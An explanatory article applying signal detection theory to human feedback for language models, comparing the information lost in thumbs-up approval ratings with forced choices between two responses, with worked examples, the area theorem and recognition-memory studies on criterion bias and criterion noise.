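# What approval ratings of single responses lose compared with a forced choice between two responses

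## Approvals, choices and the signal detection model

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people to judge the models' responses. Two kinds of judgment are especially common. An approval rating is a yes-or-no label on one response seen alone, usually a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a forced choice, the person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, with no tie allowed. Signal detection theory, from 1950s mathematical psychology, helps to work out what each kind of label depends on.

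Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread came out dense, and the model's response blames old yeast and a cold kitchen. A rater thinks this is right but a bit thin. Whether the rater clicks thumbs up or thumbs down depends partly on the response and partly on how good any response has to seem before this rater approves. A rater who saves approval for excellent work clicks down, while a more easygoing rater with the same opinion of the response clicks up. When a second response that blames the flour at great length appears next to the first, the rater picks the first without having to decide what counts as good enough.

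Labels like these shape how a model behaves. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training method of that name into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. People's labels therefore affect the language model through the reward model, and distorted labels can distort its scores. The method is now one part of a longer process that includes other steps, such as training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

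In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that goes with the book, Lambert reports that almost everyone doing this training uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and treats ratings of single responses as secondary. But many products have thumbs buttons, and developers do train on the labels they collect. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's model that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

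### Detecting a faint signal

Radar and sonar operators have to pick weak signals out of noise. Acoustics Today (2015) traces signal detection theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, which studied after the Second World War how people do this. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed a simpler task, in which an observer looks for a light signal against an evenly lit background.

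In a basic experiment, the experimenter flashes a faint light on some trials (signal trials) and not on the others (noise trials). After each trial the observer says yes or no to whether there was a flash. On a signal trial, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. On a noise trial, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of noise trials that get a yes. The miss and correct-rejection rates are 1 − H and 1 − F, so H and F together describe the observer's whole performance.

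The theory assumes that on every trial the observer has a single number, the strength of the evidence that a flash occurred. This number varies even when the light doesn't. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, mentions causes outside the observer, such as the random number of photons that arrive from a dim source, and causes inside, such as nerve cells that react differently to the same stimulus. The evidence on noise trials, which have no flash, follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The evidence on signal trials follows another of the same width but with a higher mean. The two curves overlap, so the evidence for a flash is stronger on some noise trials than on some signal trials. The observer therefore sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and says yes whenever the evidence is above it.

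Two quantities summarise this picture. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the means of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The letter c stands for how far the criterion lies above the midpoint between those means. Both come straight from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Its inverse, written Φ, turns a position back into a proportion.

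The formulas take only a few lines to derive. Put the zero of the evidence scale at the midpoint, so that the signal curve has its mean at d′/2 and the noise curve at −d′/2. The hit rate is the portion of the signal curve above the criterion, which is Φ(d′/2 − c). The false-alarm rate is the matching portion of the noise curve, Φ(−d′/2 − c). Apply z to both rates and subtract, and c cancels and leaves d′. Add them instead, and d′ cancels and leaves −2c, which explains the half and the minus sign. (Published values of c need some care. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that some authors leave out the minus sign, and Landy measures c from the noise mean.)

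Now some numbers. Suppose an observer says yes to 80% of the flashes and to 20% of the blank trials. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ comes to about 1.68 and c is 0. This observer leans neither way. Then suppose the same observer becomes stricter, or more lenient, and sees exactly as well as before:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct, if half the trials are signals |
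|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.68 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 77% |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 70% |

Both rates change a lot while d′ stays the same. The last column can mislead, because the share of correct judgments drops from 80% to 70%, which could be mistaken for a decline in the observer's eyesight. Psychologists call a tendency towards one label, whatever the evidence, response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov consider separating it from sensitivity to be the theory's major contribution to psychology. In one of their examples, a factory inspector catches fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the criterion, and a remedy that works for that would fail if the inspector were getting worse at seeing faults.

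Why would anyone's criterion sit away from the midpoint? Often for good reasons. Landy works out where an ideal observer would put it, and with c measured from the midpoint the result is

c = (1/d′) × [ln(P(noise)/P(signal)) + ln(V)]

where V is the benefit of being right rather than wrong on a noise trial, divided by the same benefit on a signal trial. If flashes come on only one trial in five and all mistakes cost the same, the observer in the example should move the criterion up to about 0.82. The hit rate then falls to about 51%, which looks dreadful, yet overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, because most trials are blank and the observer now gets nearly all of those right. Costs can push the other way. An airport screener who searches an innocent bag wastes a few minutes, while one who misses a bomb may lose a plane, so a low criterion makes sense even though bombs are rare. Real people,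 Landy adds, typically shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these trade-offs at once. It plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) as the criterion moves and sensitivity stays fixed, so the four rows of the table are points on a single curve. If an observer can't tell flashes from blanks, the curve is a straight diagonal where H equals F. Greater sensitivity bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the observer says yes to every flash and no to every blank. The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of the criterion, and it equals the proportion of correct choices an unbiased observer makes when shown a signal and a noise stimulus together and asked to pick the signal.

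An experimenter can get several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from one observer by asking for confidence on a five-point scale and treating each of the four boundaries between neighbouring ratings as a separate criterion. A plot of z(H) against z(F) should then be a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the signal and noise curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width "particularly suspect", and when it fails, d′ changes with the criterion. An experimenter can't detect unequal widths from a single pair of rates.

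### From detection to approval

The formulas for yes-or-no detection tasks can't be carried straight over to approval ratings, though the two look very similar, because the formulas require each answer to be right or wrong. In a detection task, the flash either happened or it didn't. Some questions about AI also have right answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used d′ to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. An AI teammate counted as the signal and a human as the noise, and every "AI" or "human" verdict was right or wrong. No comparable fact settles whether the response about the bread deserved its thumbs up, so there are no hits or false alarms to count.

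The psychologist Louis Thurstone met the same difficulty in the 1920s with the quality of handwriting. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he accepted that such judgments have no objective standard of correctness and based the measurement on how often people's judgments agree. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* places each specimen of handwriting on a scale at the mean excellence that people perceive in it.

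The same approach works for a language model's responses. Give each response a mean quality μ. On any one occasion the rater's perceived quality is μ plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater approves if perceived quality exceeds the criterion c. The error therefore has to be larger than c − μ, and the chance of that is

P(approve) = Φ(μ − c)

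Earlier, c was measured from the midpoint between the signal and noise curves. Here there are no such curves, so c is a position on the same scale as μ. The zero of that scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to the criterion and to the quality of every response leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose the response about yeast has μ = 1 and the one about flour has μ = 0. A lenient rater with c = 0.5 approves the yeast response with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the flour response with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%. A stricter rater with c = 1.5 approves the yeast response 31% of the time. The strict rater therefore approves the better response as often as the lenient rater approves the worse one, and someone who sees only the approval rate cannot tell which case it is.

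Sensitivity, d′, can still be computed, but it now measures how far apart two responses are for one rater. The yeast response serves as the signal and the flour response as the noise. For the lenient rater, z(0.69) − z(0.31) is about 1, which is the difference between the two mean qualities. In general, d′ = (μ₁ − c) − (μ₂ − c) = μ₁ − μ₂, so c cancels. This requires c to be the same for both responses, so criterion noise, the random movement of c from one judgment to the next, makes the result slightly inaccurate.

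This model is an assumption, and parts of it are shaky. The quantity μ is an average impression of a response, whose true quality is usually unknown. If a rater finds confident mistakes convincing, the mistakes raise μ. The model also assumes the same spread of error for every response. Thurstone expected the spread to differ between handwriting specimens, because people see an ambiguous specimen very differently from one occasion to the next. A joke that a rater finds funny only on some days might also have a larger spread. With an error of standard deviation σ, the formula becomes Φ((μ − c)/σ), and a response one unit above the criterion gets 84% approval if σ is 1 but only 69% if σ is 2.

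Lambert makes a more basic objection, which applies to any single scale of quality. Preferences have many dimensions, drift over time and depend on how someone frames the question. In complicated cases they can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No three values of μ can produce such a cycle except by chance. The objection is fair, but a reward model makes the same simplification when it reduces a response to one score, so the signal detection model is at least no cruder than the reward model it helps to explain.

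### Choosing between two responses

For choices, the theory is older than signal detection itself. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that a judge who compares two specimens forms a noisy impression of each and picks whichever seems better at that moment. The full law allows the two errors to have different spreads and to be correlated, as they would be if a generous mood made both specimens look better. In the simplest version, Case V, the errors are independent and equally large. Each has a variance of 1 on the scale used here, so their difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

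P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√2)

The yeast response, one unit better than the flour response, wins about 76% of the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess players in the 1920s. The model gives each item a positive strength π and sets the probability that A beats B at π_A/(π_A + π_B). With λ = ln π, this probability becomes 1/(1 + e^−(λ_A − λ_B)). As in Thurstone's model, it depends only on a difference, here λ_A − λ_B, but it follows the logistic curve instead of the normal curve.

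The choice of curve hardly matters in practice. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, say that the fitted models are usually very similar, though the units differ. A 76% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 1 on the quality scale above and about 1.15 in λ. Reward models normally use the logistic version. The reward model's score for a response is its λ, and training adjusts the scores so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports from long experience with food and consumer tests that the model usually fits well. When it doesn't, the cause is often an item with a characteristic that the others lack, which influences the judges whenever that item is in a pair.

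## How a forced choice removes the rater's criterion

Thurstone's formula for choices has no c in it, and neither does the Bradley–Terry formula. The criterion cancels in one line of algebra.

Take the two responses about the dense loaf again. Write X_A for the rater's perceived quality of the yeast response (A) and X_B for that of the flour response (B). The rater approves A if X_A − c is above zero, and B if X_B − c is. Suppose the rater chooses between them by asking which one clears the criterion by more. The difference between the two margins is

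(X_A − c) − (X_B − c) = X_A − X_B

and c has gone. Strictness shrinks both margins by the same amount, so it can't change which of them is larger. A rater who forgets about the criterion and simply picks whatever seems better makes the same choice every time.

How often is that choice right? The difference X_A − X_B has a mean of μ_A − μ_B, which is the d′ of the pair. Its standard deviation is √2, as in Thurstone's Case V, because the variances of independent errors add up even in a subtraction. If A is the better response, the rater chooses correctly whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

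P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

A choice counts as "correct" here if the rater picks the response with the higher mean quality by that rater's own standard. Approval ratings need a stronger convention for the comparison: the rater should approve the better response and reject the worse one, even though real raters may be happy with both.

### A pair one standard deviation apart

The yeast response is one unit better than the flour response, so d′ is 1. The lenient rater's criterion, c = 0.5, is halfway between the two mean qualities, and the strict rater's criterion, c = 1.5, is one standard deviation higher. The last row of the table shows the results when the rater labels the two responses separately.

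| | Criterion halfway | Criterion one standard deviation stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the better response | 69% | 31% |
| Approves the worse response | 31% | 7% |
| Correct approval ratings | 69% | 62% |
| Correct forced choices | 76% | 76% |
| Both responses get the same label | 43% | 67% |

With the halfway criterion, both responses get a thumbs up in 21% of pairs (0.69 × 0.31) and both get a thumbs down in another 21%, for a total of 43% when added before rounding. The stricter rater hardly ever approves both but rejects both 65% of the time. In all these pairs, the two labels don't show which response the rater thought was better.

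These ties account for the whole difference in accuracy between the two kinds of label. When two responses get different approval labels, one impression lies above c and the other below it, so a forced choice based on the same impressions would agree with the labels. With the halfway criterion, approval labels order 48% of pairs correctly and just under 10% incorrectly. Tossing a coin for the ties brings accuracy to 69%, the same as for single approvals. But a rater forced to choose would get 66% of the tied pairs right, because two impressions on the same side of the criterion are still usually in the right order. The strict criterion produces more ties, so more pairs are decided by coin toss and accuracy drops to 62%.

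### Two looks instead of one

In the model, the forced choice gives 76% rather than 69% because the rater has two impressions instead of one. Each impression has exactly the same error as before, so the rater doesn't perceive quality more sharply when comparing. A poor impression of the flour response is evidence in favour of the yeast response, and a rater who sees only the yeast response lacks that evidence.

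A second look at a single response can raise accuracy as much as a forced choice does. Suppose the rater forms two independent impressions of one response and averages them. The error of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√2, so the gap between the two mean qualities, measured in those standard deviations, grows from d′ to √2 × d′. With a halfway criterion, accuracy becomes Φ(√2 × d′/2), which equals Φ(d′/√2), or 76% when d′ is 1. But the second look doesn't protect the rater from a misplaced criterion. If c is one unit too high, accuracy is only 61%. So the forced choice has two advantages over the approval rating, an extra impression and the absence of a criterion, and only the extra impression produces the √2.

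If experimenters treat "left" and "right" as the two answers in a forced choice and compute z(H) − z(F), the result is √2 times the ordinary d′, so they have to correct for this when they compare the two tasks. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, divide by √2 to return to the scale of single judgments.

A forced choice also cancels errors that the two impressions share. A generous mood that adds 0.7 to both impressions disappears from the difference, just as c does. If half the variance of each error is shared, the difference has a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2, and the rater chooses correctly 84% of the time. Approval ratings don't benefit, because they don't involve subtracting one impression from the other.

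### The area theorem

So far we have assumed that the errors follow normal curves of equal width, an assumption that Stanislaw and Todorov distrust. But forced-choice accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve even without normal curves or equal widths. The psychologist David Green discovered this result, called the area theorem. Hanley and McNeil credit it to Green and John Swets, and use it to give the area a concrete meaning. According to a 2021 profile in Acoustics Today, Green concluded that although perception is private, the percentage of correct choices and the area under the curve both measure sensitivity objectively.

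To prove this, suppose an observer sees one flash and one blank and picks whichever gives the stronger evidence. If the evidence from the blank is 1.3, the observer is right when the evidence from the flash exceeds 1.3. The chance of that is the hit rate of someone doing the yes-or-no task with a criterion of 1.3. Each blank acts as the criterion for the flash paired with it, so accuracy over many pairs is the average hit rate over all those criteria.

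The hit rate is the height of the ROC curve. If each blank's evidence is used as a criterion, the resulting false-alarm rates are spread evenly along the horizontal axis. The tenth of the blanks with the strongest evidence give rates below 0.1, the next tenth give rates between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This follows from the definition of the false-alarm rate, whatever the shape of the curves. The average height of a curve over an axis of length 1 is the area under it, which completes the proof. *Assumption Violations in Forced-Choice Recognition Judgments* (Kellen, Singmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the same proof in symbols. It rescales the evidence so that the noise values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which leaves the order of every pair unchanged.

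Accuracy with a single criterion is also an area. One straight line runs from the bottom left corner of the graph to the observer's one point, and another runs from there to the top right corner. If half the trials are signals, the area under these lines is the proportion of correct yes-or-no answers. As Kellen and colleagues point out, this area can't exceed the area under the full curve, provided the curve keeps getting less steep from left to right. In the bread example, the two criteria are two points on one curve. The areas under the lines through them are 69% and 62% of the square, and the area under the curve is 76%.

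It matters that a forced choice doesn't assume normal curves, because d′ corrects for the criterion only if the curves have the right shape. Brady and colleagues show how badly the correction can fail, using two invented people, Tim and John, who look at 1,000 objects and later have to recognise them in a set that also contains 1,000 new ones. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones. John says "old" to 800 of the old objects and 150 of the new ones. These rates give Tim a d′ of 1.28 and John a d′ of 1.88, and the other standard measures also favour John.

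But Brady and colleagues gave Tim the better memory. Tim is just readier to say "old", and with a criterion as strict as John's he would recognise 850 of the old objects and wrongly accept only 100 new ones. When they simulated a forced choice between random pairs of old and new objects, Tim got 87.8% right and John 78.9%. (John's 78.9% is lower than the 82.5% he scores on single objects. That is possible only because his ROC curve doesn't flatten steadily, as Kellen and colleagues require.)

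### Tests with remembered words

The theorem describes people only if they pick the stronger of two impressions, and if those impressions are the same ones they would use to judge single items. Memory experiments are a good way to test these assumptions because the experimenter knows which words a person has studied.

In *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009) analysed data from 33 of the 34 students they recruited. Each student studied 280 words for five seconds each. The test then mixed 140 single words, half of them studied, with 140 pairs of one studied and one new word. Students rated single words on a six-step scale from "certain no" to "certain yes", and pairs on a similar scale from "certain left" to "certain right". This design changes the question while keeping the memories the same. They also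 reanalysed data from 29 people in a very similar experiment that David Smith and Matthew Duncan published in 2004.

In both experiments, the accuracy predicted from single-word answers accounted for about 69% of the variation between people in actual forced-choice accuracy. Different versions of signal detection theory predicted it almost equally well, so these results can't show which version is true.

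The shape of the single-word ROC curves was more revealing. The version with equally wide curves gave an acceptable fit for only about 60% of the people, because the evidence for old words varied more than the evidence for new ones. Jang and colleagues then fitted each version to both kinds of answer at once, which forced it to respect its own predicted link between them. The version with unequal widths came out best in both experiments, though its lead over the rivals in their own data was modest. For that version the choice formula becomes

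P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two errors. With both equal to 1, the familiar √2 returns. If A is a joke whose appeal varies a lot from day to day, with σ_A = 2, a lead of one unit wins only 67% of the time instead of 76%. There is still no c in the formula, so unequal widths spoil the exact √2 relation and leave the main result alone.

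Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002) dispute this account of memory. In *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, they fitted several models to both kinds of test and concluded that the traditional signal detection model distorts accuracy. In line with Andrew Yonelinas's model, they think recognition combines familiarity, which comes in degrees, with recollection, which either happens or doesn't.

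Smith and Duncan objected that Kroll and colleagues had mostly compared their model with the weak equal-width version, and that many combinations of settings predict the same percentage correct. They estimated each model's settings separately from the two tests, checked how well the two sets of estimates matched, and rejected the two-process model. Jang and colleagues also rejected it, but found a flaw in Smith and Duncan's method. When they applied it to artificial data generated from the two-process model, the comparison still favored the wrong model. Their own method, which fitted both tests jointly, identified the correct one. In *Recognition receiver operating characteristic asymmetry* (2023), Ian Dobbins, who worked on the 2002 study, fitted both models to old-or-new answers and used them to predict performance on a three-way choice test. The models' predictions differ on that test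 because the unequal-width model predicts poorer choices when the evidence for old items is more variable.

The two sides disagree about the form memory evidence takes, but both accept that a person's readiness to say yes affects the answers to single words. Kroll and colleagues also concluded that the two tests rely on the same memory processes. The area theorem applies to either model, provided people choose the item with the stronger evidence.

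Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) tested the assumptions more directly in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*. They derived testable consequences from five properties of signal detection models, including the independence of impressions from different items, and ran an experiment for each property. They also worked out how yes-or-no answers, choices and rankings constrain one another, which let them reconstruct a yes-or-no ROC curve without relying on yes-or-no answers alone. The results supported the theory overall.

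As a further check from vision research, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, measured the contrast at which an observer's d′ reaches 1, using yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks with the same people. They included the √2 in the forced-choice model. The average thresholds from the tasks differed by less than 0.5 decibels on the study's scale, or about 12% in contrast.

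### When people judge only one item

A more awkward objection is that people may not compare the two options at all. William Hockley found in 1984 that when two words were shown one above the other, people were faster and more accurate if the word they had studied was on top. Jou, Flores and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of weak versus strong relational judgments on response bias*, found a similar preference for the left-hand word when the words were side by side. They suspected that people sometimes recognised the left word and chose it without fully comparing the two.

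To test this, Jou and colleagues added trick pairs in which both words were old or both were new. People took much longer to choose between two new words than between two old ones. This would be expected if recognising either word is enough to trigger a choice, since people have nothing to recognise when both words are new.

In *Eye movements in forced-choice recognition*, Starns, Chen and Staub (2017) tracked where participants looked and found that they sometimes chose a word without looking at the other one. Participants did this most often when they looked first at the old (studied) word and correctly picked it. They were less accurate when they looked first at the new word.

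There are two ways to explain a preference for one side, and they have different consequences for the criterion. One is a position criterion: the person compares both items but demands less evidence for the left than for the right. If k is the amount by which the first item has to beat the second, measured in standard deviations of the difference, then

P(first over second) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√2 − k)

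Lesmes and colleagues include a term like k for a preference between two time intervals. With k = −0.3, a person chooses the first of two equally good items 62% of the time. When d′ is 1, accuracy is 84% if the better item comes first and 66% if it comes second. The average is 75%, barely below the unbiased 76%, so overall accuracy can hide a large preference for one position. Showing the better item first in half the pairs makes the preference visible, and averaging z(0.84) and z(0.66) then recovers d′/√2, apart from rounding. Because k measures only a preference for position, a rater can become stricter about quality without changing it.

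Judging one item alone is a bigger problem, because it brings c back. Suppose that on a share ω of trials a person considers only the first item, picks it if it clears the criterion and otherwise picks the second. Then

P(first over second) = ω × Φ(μ₁ − c) + (1 − ω) × Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√2)

If ω is 0.2 and the rater is as strict as in the right-hand column of the table, the rater chooses the better response 67% of the time when it comes first and 79% when it comes second. A rater who is too lenient by the same amount shows the reverse pattern. The choices now depend on how strict the rater is, which a forced choice ought to prevent.

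Kellen and colleagues tried to measure ω in the combined data from Smith and Duncan and from Jang and colleagues, which covered 63 people. They fitted the ordinary comparison model and two extensions of it. In the first, as in the formula above, a person who doesn't recognise the left word picks the right one. In the second, based on the eye-tracking results, that person then compares the two words. Neither extension fitted significantly better than the ordinary model. The best estimate of ω was exactly zero for more than half the people, and the ordinary model gave the best trade-off between fit and simplicity for 87%. People also did no better when the old word was on the left (77% correct) than when it was on the right (79%).

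An estimate of ω can't go below zero, so it will average above zero even if nobody skips the comparison. The averages of 0.09 and 0.20 therefore don't necessarily mean that anyone did. To check whether their test could have missed a real effect, Kellen and colleagues simulated data in which everyone judged the left word alone on a fifth of the trials. The test detected this in at least 97% of the simulations.

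That is good evidence about one experimental design, but Kellen and colleagues don't extend it to all others. They think a small position criterion could explain the results of Hockley and of Jou and colleagues. Starns and colleagues had placed the two words at opposite edges of the screen to make the eye movements easy to classify, which may have encouraged people to stop at the first word. Brady and colleagues think the problem is usually minor, but still advise experimenters to balance the positions, tell participants they have done so, and check afterwards that people chose each side about equally often.

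Raters comparing two chatbot responses may be less prone to favor one side than people choosing which of two words they have seen before. Jou and colleagues ran a further experiment in which people had to say which of two items was higher or lower on some attribute, and the preference for one side disappeared. "Which is better?" also requires a comparison, while "which have you seen before?" can be answered from a single word. But two long responses take far more effort to read than two words, so raters are more tempted to stop early.

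Even a rater who compares properly may let absolute quality back in when asked for more than a choice. In *Confidence in forced-choice recognition*, people were more confident when the evidence for the chosen item was stronger, but also when the evidence for the rejected item was stronger. They were probably rating the strength of the chosen item alone, rather than the gap between the two, since an item that beats a strong rival has to be strong itself. If raters of responses do the same, "much better" will partly mean "very good". A rater who can declare a tie also needs a new cut-off for how small a difference counts as none.

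## How shifts in the criterion distort approvals

So far, we have assumed that each rater has a fixed criterion. In practice, some raters are always stricter than others, and one rater's criterion can drift over an afternoon, depend on the last few responses, or vary randomly from one label to the next. These differences affect approval ratings but not a choice between two responses compared at the same moment, because the rater applies the same criterion to both. They can make the order of two responses slightly less clear or reverse it completely, depending mostly on whether the criterion varies systematically with which response is being rated.

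### What moves a criterion

Some differences in criteria between people may be stable. *Signal detection with criterion noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) cites unpublished data on narcissism and false alarms as evidence that criteria in memory tests vary with personality, but gives no effect size. As an illustration of scale, if two raters perceive a response in the same way but one approves it 84% of the time and the other 50%, their criteria are one unit apart.

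Evidence that the criterion drifts goes back to at least 1920. In many experiments since then, people have given longer runs of the same answer than chance would produce, even when the stimuli came in random order. The cause of these runs is harder to establish. Benjamin and colleagues imagine a participant who gets hungry or bored halfway through an experiment. That person may take in less of each stimulus or apply the criterion less consistently, and either could produce the same runs.

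People also adjust their criteria to the material. In memory tests, they seem to consider how well they think they have learned the items and how hard the new items are to rule out. But Benjamin and colleagues list experiments in which the expected shift did not occur, and the shifts that do occur are rarely of the ideal size.

If raters of chatbots adjust in this way, approval rates will understate progress. Suppose a new version of a model improves every response by half a unit. The lenient rater from the bread example, who used to approve the yeast response 69% of the time, would approve the improved one 84% of the time if their criterion stayed the same. If the criterion rises by a quarter of a unit, the approval rate reaches only 77%. If it rises by half a unit, the rate stays at 69% despite the improvement.

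The criterion could vary randomly because people have to remember it from one trial to the next. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with amnesia patients that fits this idea. Compared with healthy people, the patients were no worse at yes-or-no recognition than at forced choice early in the test, but they fell behind on later yes-or-no trials, as would happen if their criterion became less stable over time. Earlier comparisons of the two tasks in amnesia had given conflicting results, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

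The problem seems to get worse when people have several criteria to remember. In another experiment that Benjamin and colleagues cite, people distinguished studied words from new ones best when they answered yes or no, less well on a four-point scale and worst on an eight-point scale. A thumbs button needs only one criterion, so this problem may affect it less than a five-star rating. A 1994 study of line lengths by Anne-Marie Bonnel and Jeff Miller found that people's criterion varied more than their perception of the lines.

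### How noise lowers sensitivity

Let the criterion vary around its average c with a normal distribution, and write σ for its standard deviation in units of perceptual error. The rater approves when perceived quality exceeds the criterion of the moment. What matters is therefore the difference between two random quantities, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of σ². If they are independent, the difference has a variance of 1 + σ², which gives

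P(approve) = Φ((μ − c)/√(1 + σ²))

To find the sensitivity that the labels show, apply z to the approval rates of two responses and subtract. The average criterion cancels as before, but the square root stays:

d′(effective) = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(1 + σ²) = d′/√(1 + σ²)

Benjamin and colleagues derive the same formula for hits and false alarms. The table applies it to the strict rater from the bread example, whose average criterion is 1.5.

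| Criterion noise σ | Effective d′ | Approves the better response | Approves the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 33% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 36% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 41% | 25% |

A little noise has little effect on approval rates, because they depend on σ². As the noise grows, the strict rater's approval rates rise towards 50%, and this rater approves the worse response more than three times as often in the last row as in the first. A lenient rater's rates would fall towards 50%. The forced choice is right 76% of the time in every row.

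When σ is 1, the formula for approval becomes Φ((μ − c)/√2), which is Thurstone's formula for a choice. The rater's criterion is then as noisy as their perception, so they are in effect comparing each response with an imagined response of quality c, which they judge afresh each time. This adds as much error as a comparison with a real second response would, but provides no information about that second response.

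The pull towards 50% may also help explain Landy's observation that people don't shift their criterion far enough when signals are rare or common. Benjamin and colleagues show that criterion noise can make people seem to shift too little. If flashes are rare and an observer sets the average criterion correctly, the noise will still produce too many yeses.

### Is the noise in the criterion or in perception?

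Noise in perception and noise in the criterion are hard to tell apart because only their total variance, 1 + σ², affects the approval rate. An observer with perfectly steady perception and a shifting criterion can produce the same hits and false alarms as one with noisy perception and a fixed criterion.

Cabrera, Lu and Dosher (2015), in *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*, explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. An experiment with N kinds of stimulus and M criteria yields NM proportions, while the general model has 2(N + M) − 2 unknown means and spreads. A thumbs button has one criterion, so N responses yield only N approval rates for estimating 2N unknowns. More labels make each approval rate more precise but don't change the number of rates or unknowns.

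Perceptual noise and shifts in the criterion add the same noise to approval ratings, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting what a forced choice would gain. Suppose the approval rates of two responses show an effective d′ of 0.71. If all the noise is perceptual, a forced choice will be right 69% of the time. If half the variance comes from the criterion, a forced choice removes that half and will be right 76% of the time.

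Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the two in an experiment. Nineteen students studied 210 words, one at a time, for 1.5 seconds each. They then judged 180 sets of one, two or four words, rating each set as a whole on a six-point scale. Each set contained only studied words or only new ones.

The idea is that a person who averages the impressions from n words has a perceptual variance of 1/n instead of 1, but still uses the criterion only once per set. In the simple case of equally wide curves, effective sensitivity is therefore

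d′(effective) = d′/√(1/n + σ²)

Without criterion noise, sensitivity should double between one word and four. It rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 0.64 to 1.10 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths. The formula gives a σ of roughly 0.37 for that shortfall, enough to lower the d′ of single words by about 6%. Even this estimate may be too high, because sensitivity would also fall short of doubling if a student skimmed two of the four words.

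Benjamin and colleagues relied on a fuller analysis, in which they fitted several models to each student's ratings. A model with criterion noise performed best for 16 students. On average, it had an 82% chance of being the best model, against 13% for the same model without criterion noise. They concluded that criterion noise can be "quite substantial". In their best model, studying a word made the evidence for it far more variable than the usual analysis suggests, and criterion noise hid much of this variation.

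The result depends on the assumption that each student kept the same average criteria for sets of one, two and four words. With that restriction, the noisy model scored 116 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and the noise-free model scored 128. When Benjamin and colleagues let the criteria differ between set sizes, the noise-free model fitted better, scoring 146 against the noisy model's 154. Both scores were worse than those of the restricted models, partly because the measure penalises extra parameters. But if students did change their criteria with set size, fitting a model with fixed average criteria could make deliberate adjustment look like random noise.

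Benjamin and colleagues ran simulations to check that the noisy model didn't win just because it was more flexible. It won only when they had added criterion noise to the artificial data, and it once lost even though the data contained that noise. These checks are reassuring about the shape of the curves, but they don't rule out that people adjusted their criteria between set sizes, because the simulated people without criterion noise kept the same criteria for every set size.

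The widths of the curves for studied and new words are also hard to reconcile with the noisy model. Criterion noise adds the same variance to both curves, which makes their widths look more alike. In larger sets the perceptual variance shrinks but the criterion variance doesn't, so the widths should look even more alike. Instead, the estimated ratio of the two widths fell further below 1, from 0.78 for single words to 0.62 for sets of four.

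Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that criterion noise was very small. They also ran a new experiment that combined confidence ratings with a task in which people compared four items. Comparing items needs no criterion, so that task should measure perceptual noise alone. Any extra noise in the ratings must therefore come from the criterion, and they found hardly any.

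Benjamin replied in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) that he saw no good reason to reject every model that keeps the criteria the same across set sizes, and he questioned whether ranking tasks are always free of bias. If people's rankings have faults of their own, they understate how well people perceive the items, and criterion noise in the ratings will look smaller than it is. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann answered with further analyses in *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory* (2013).

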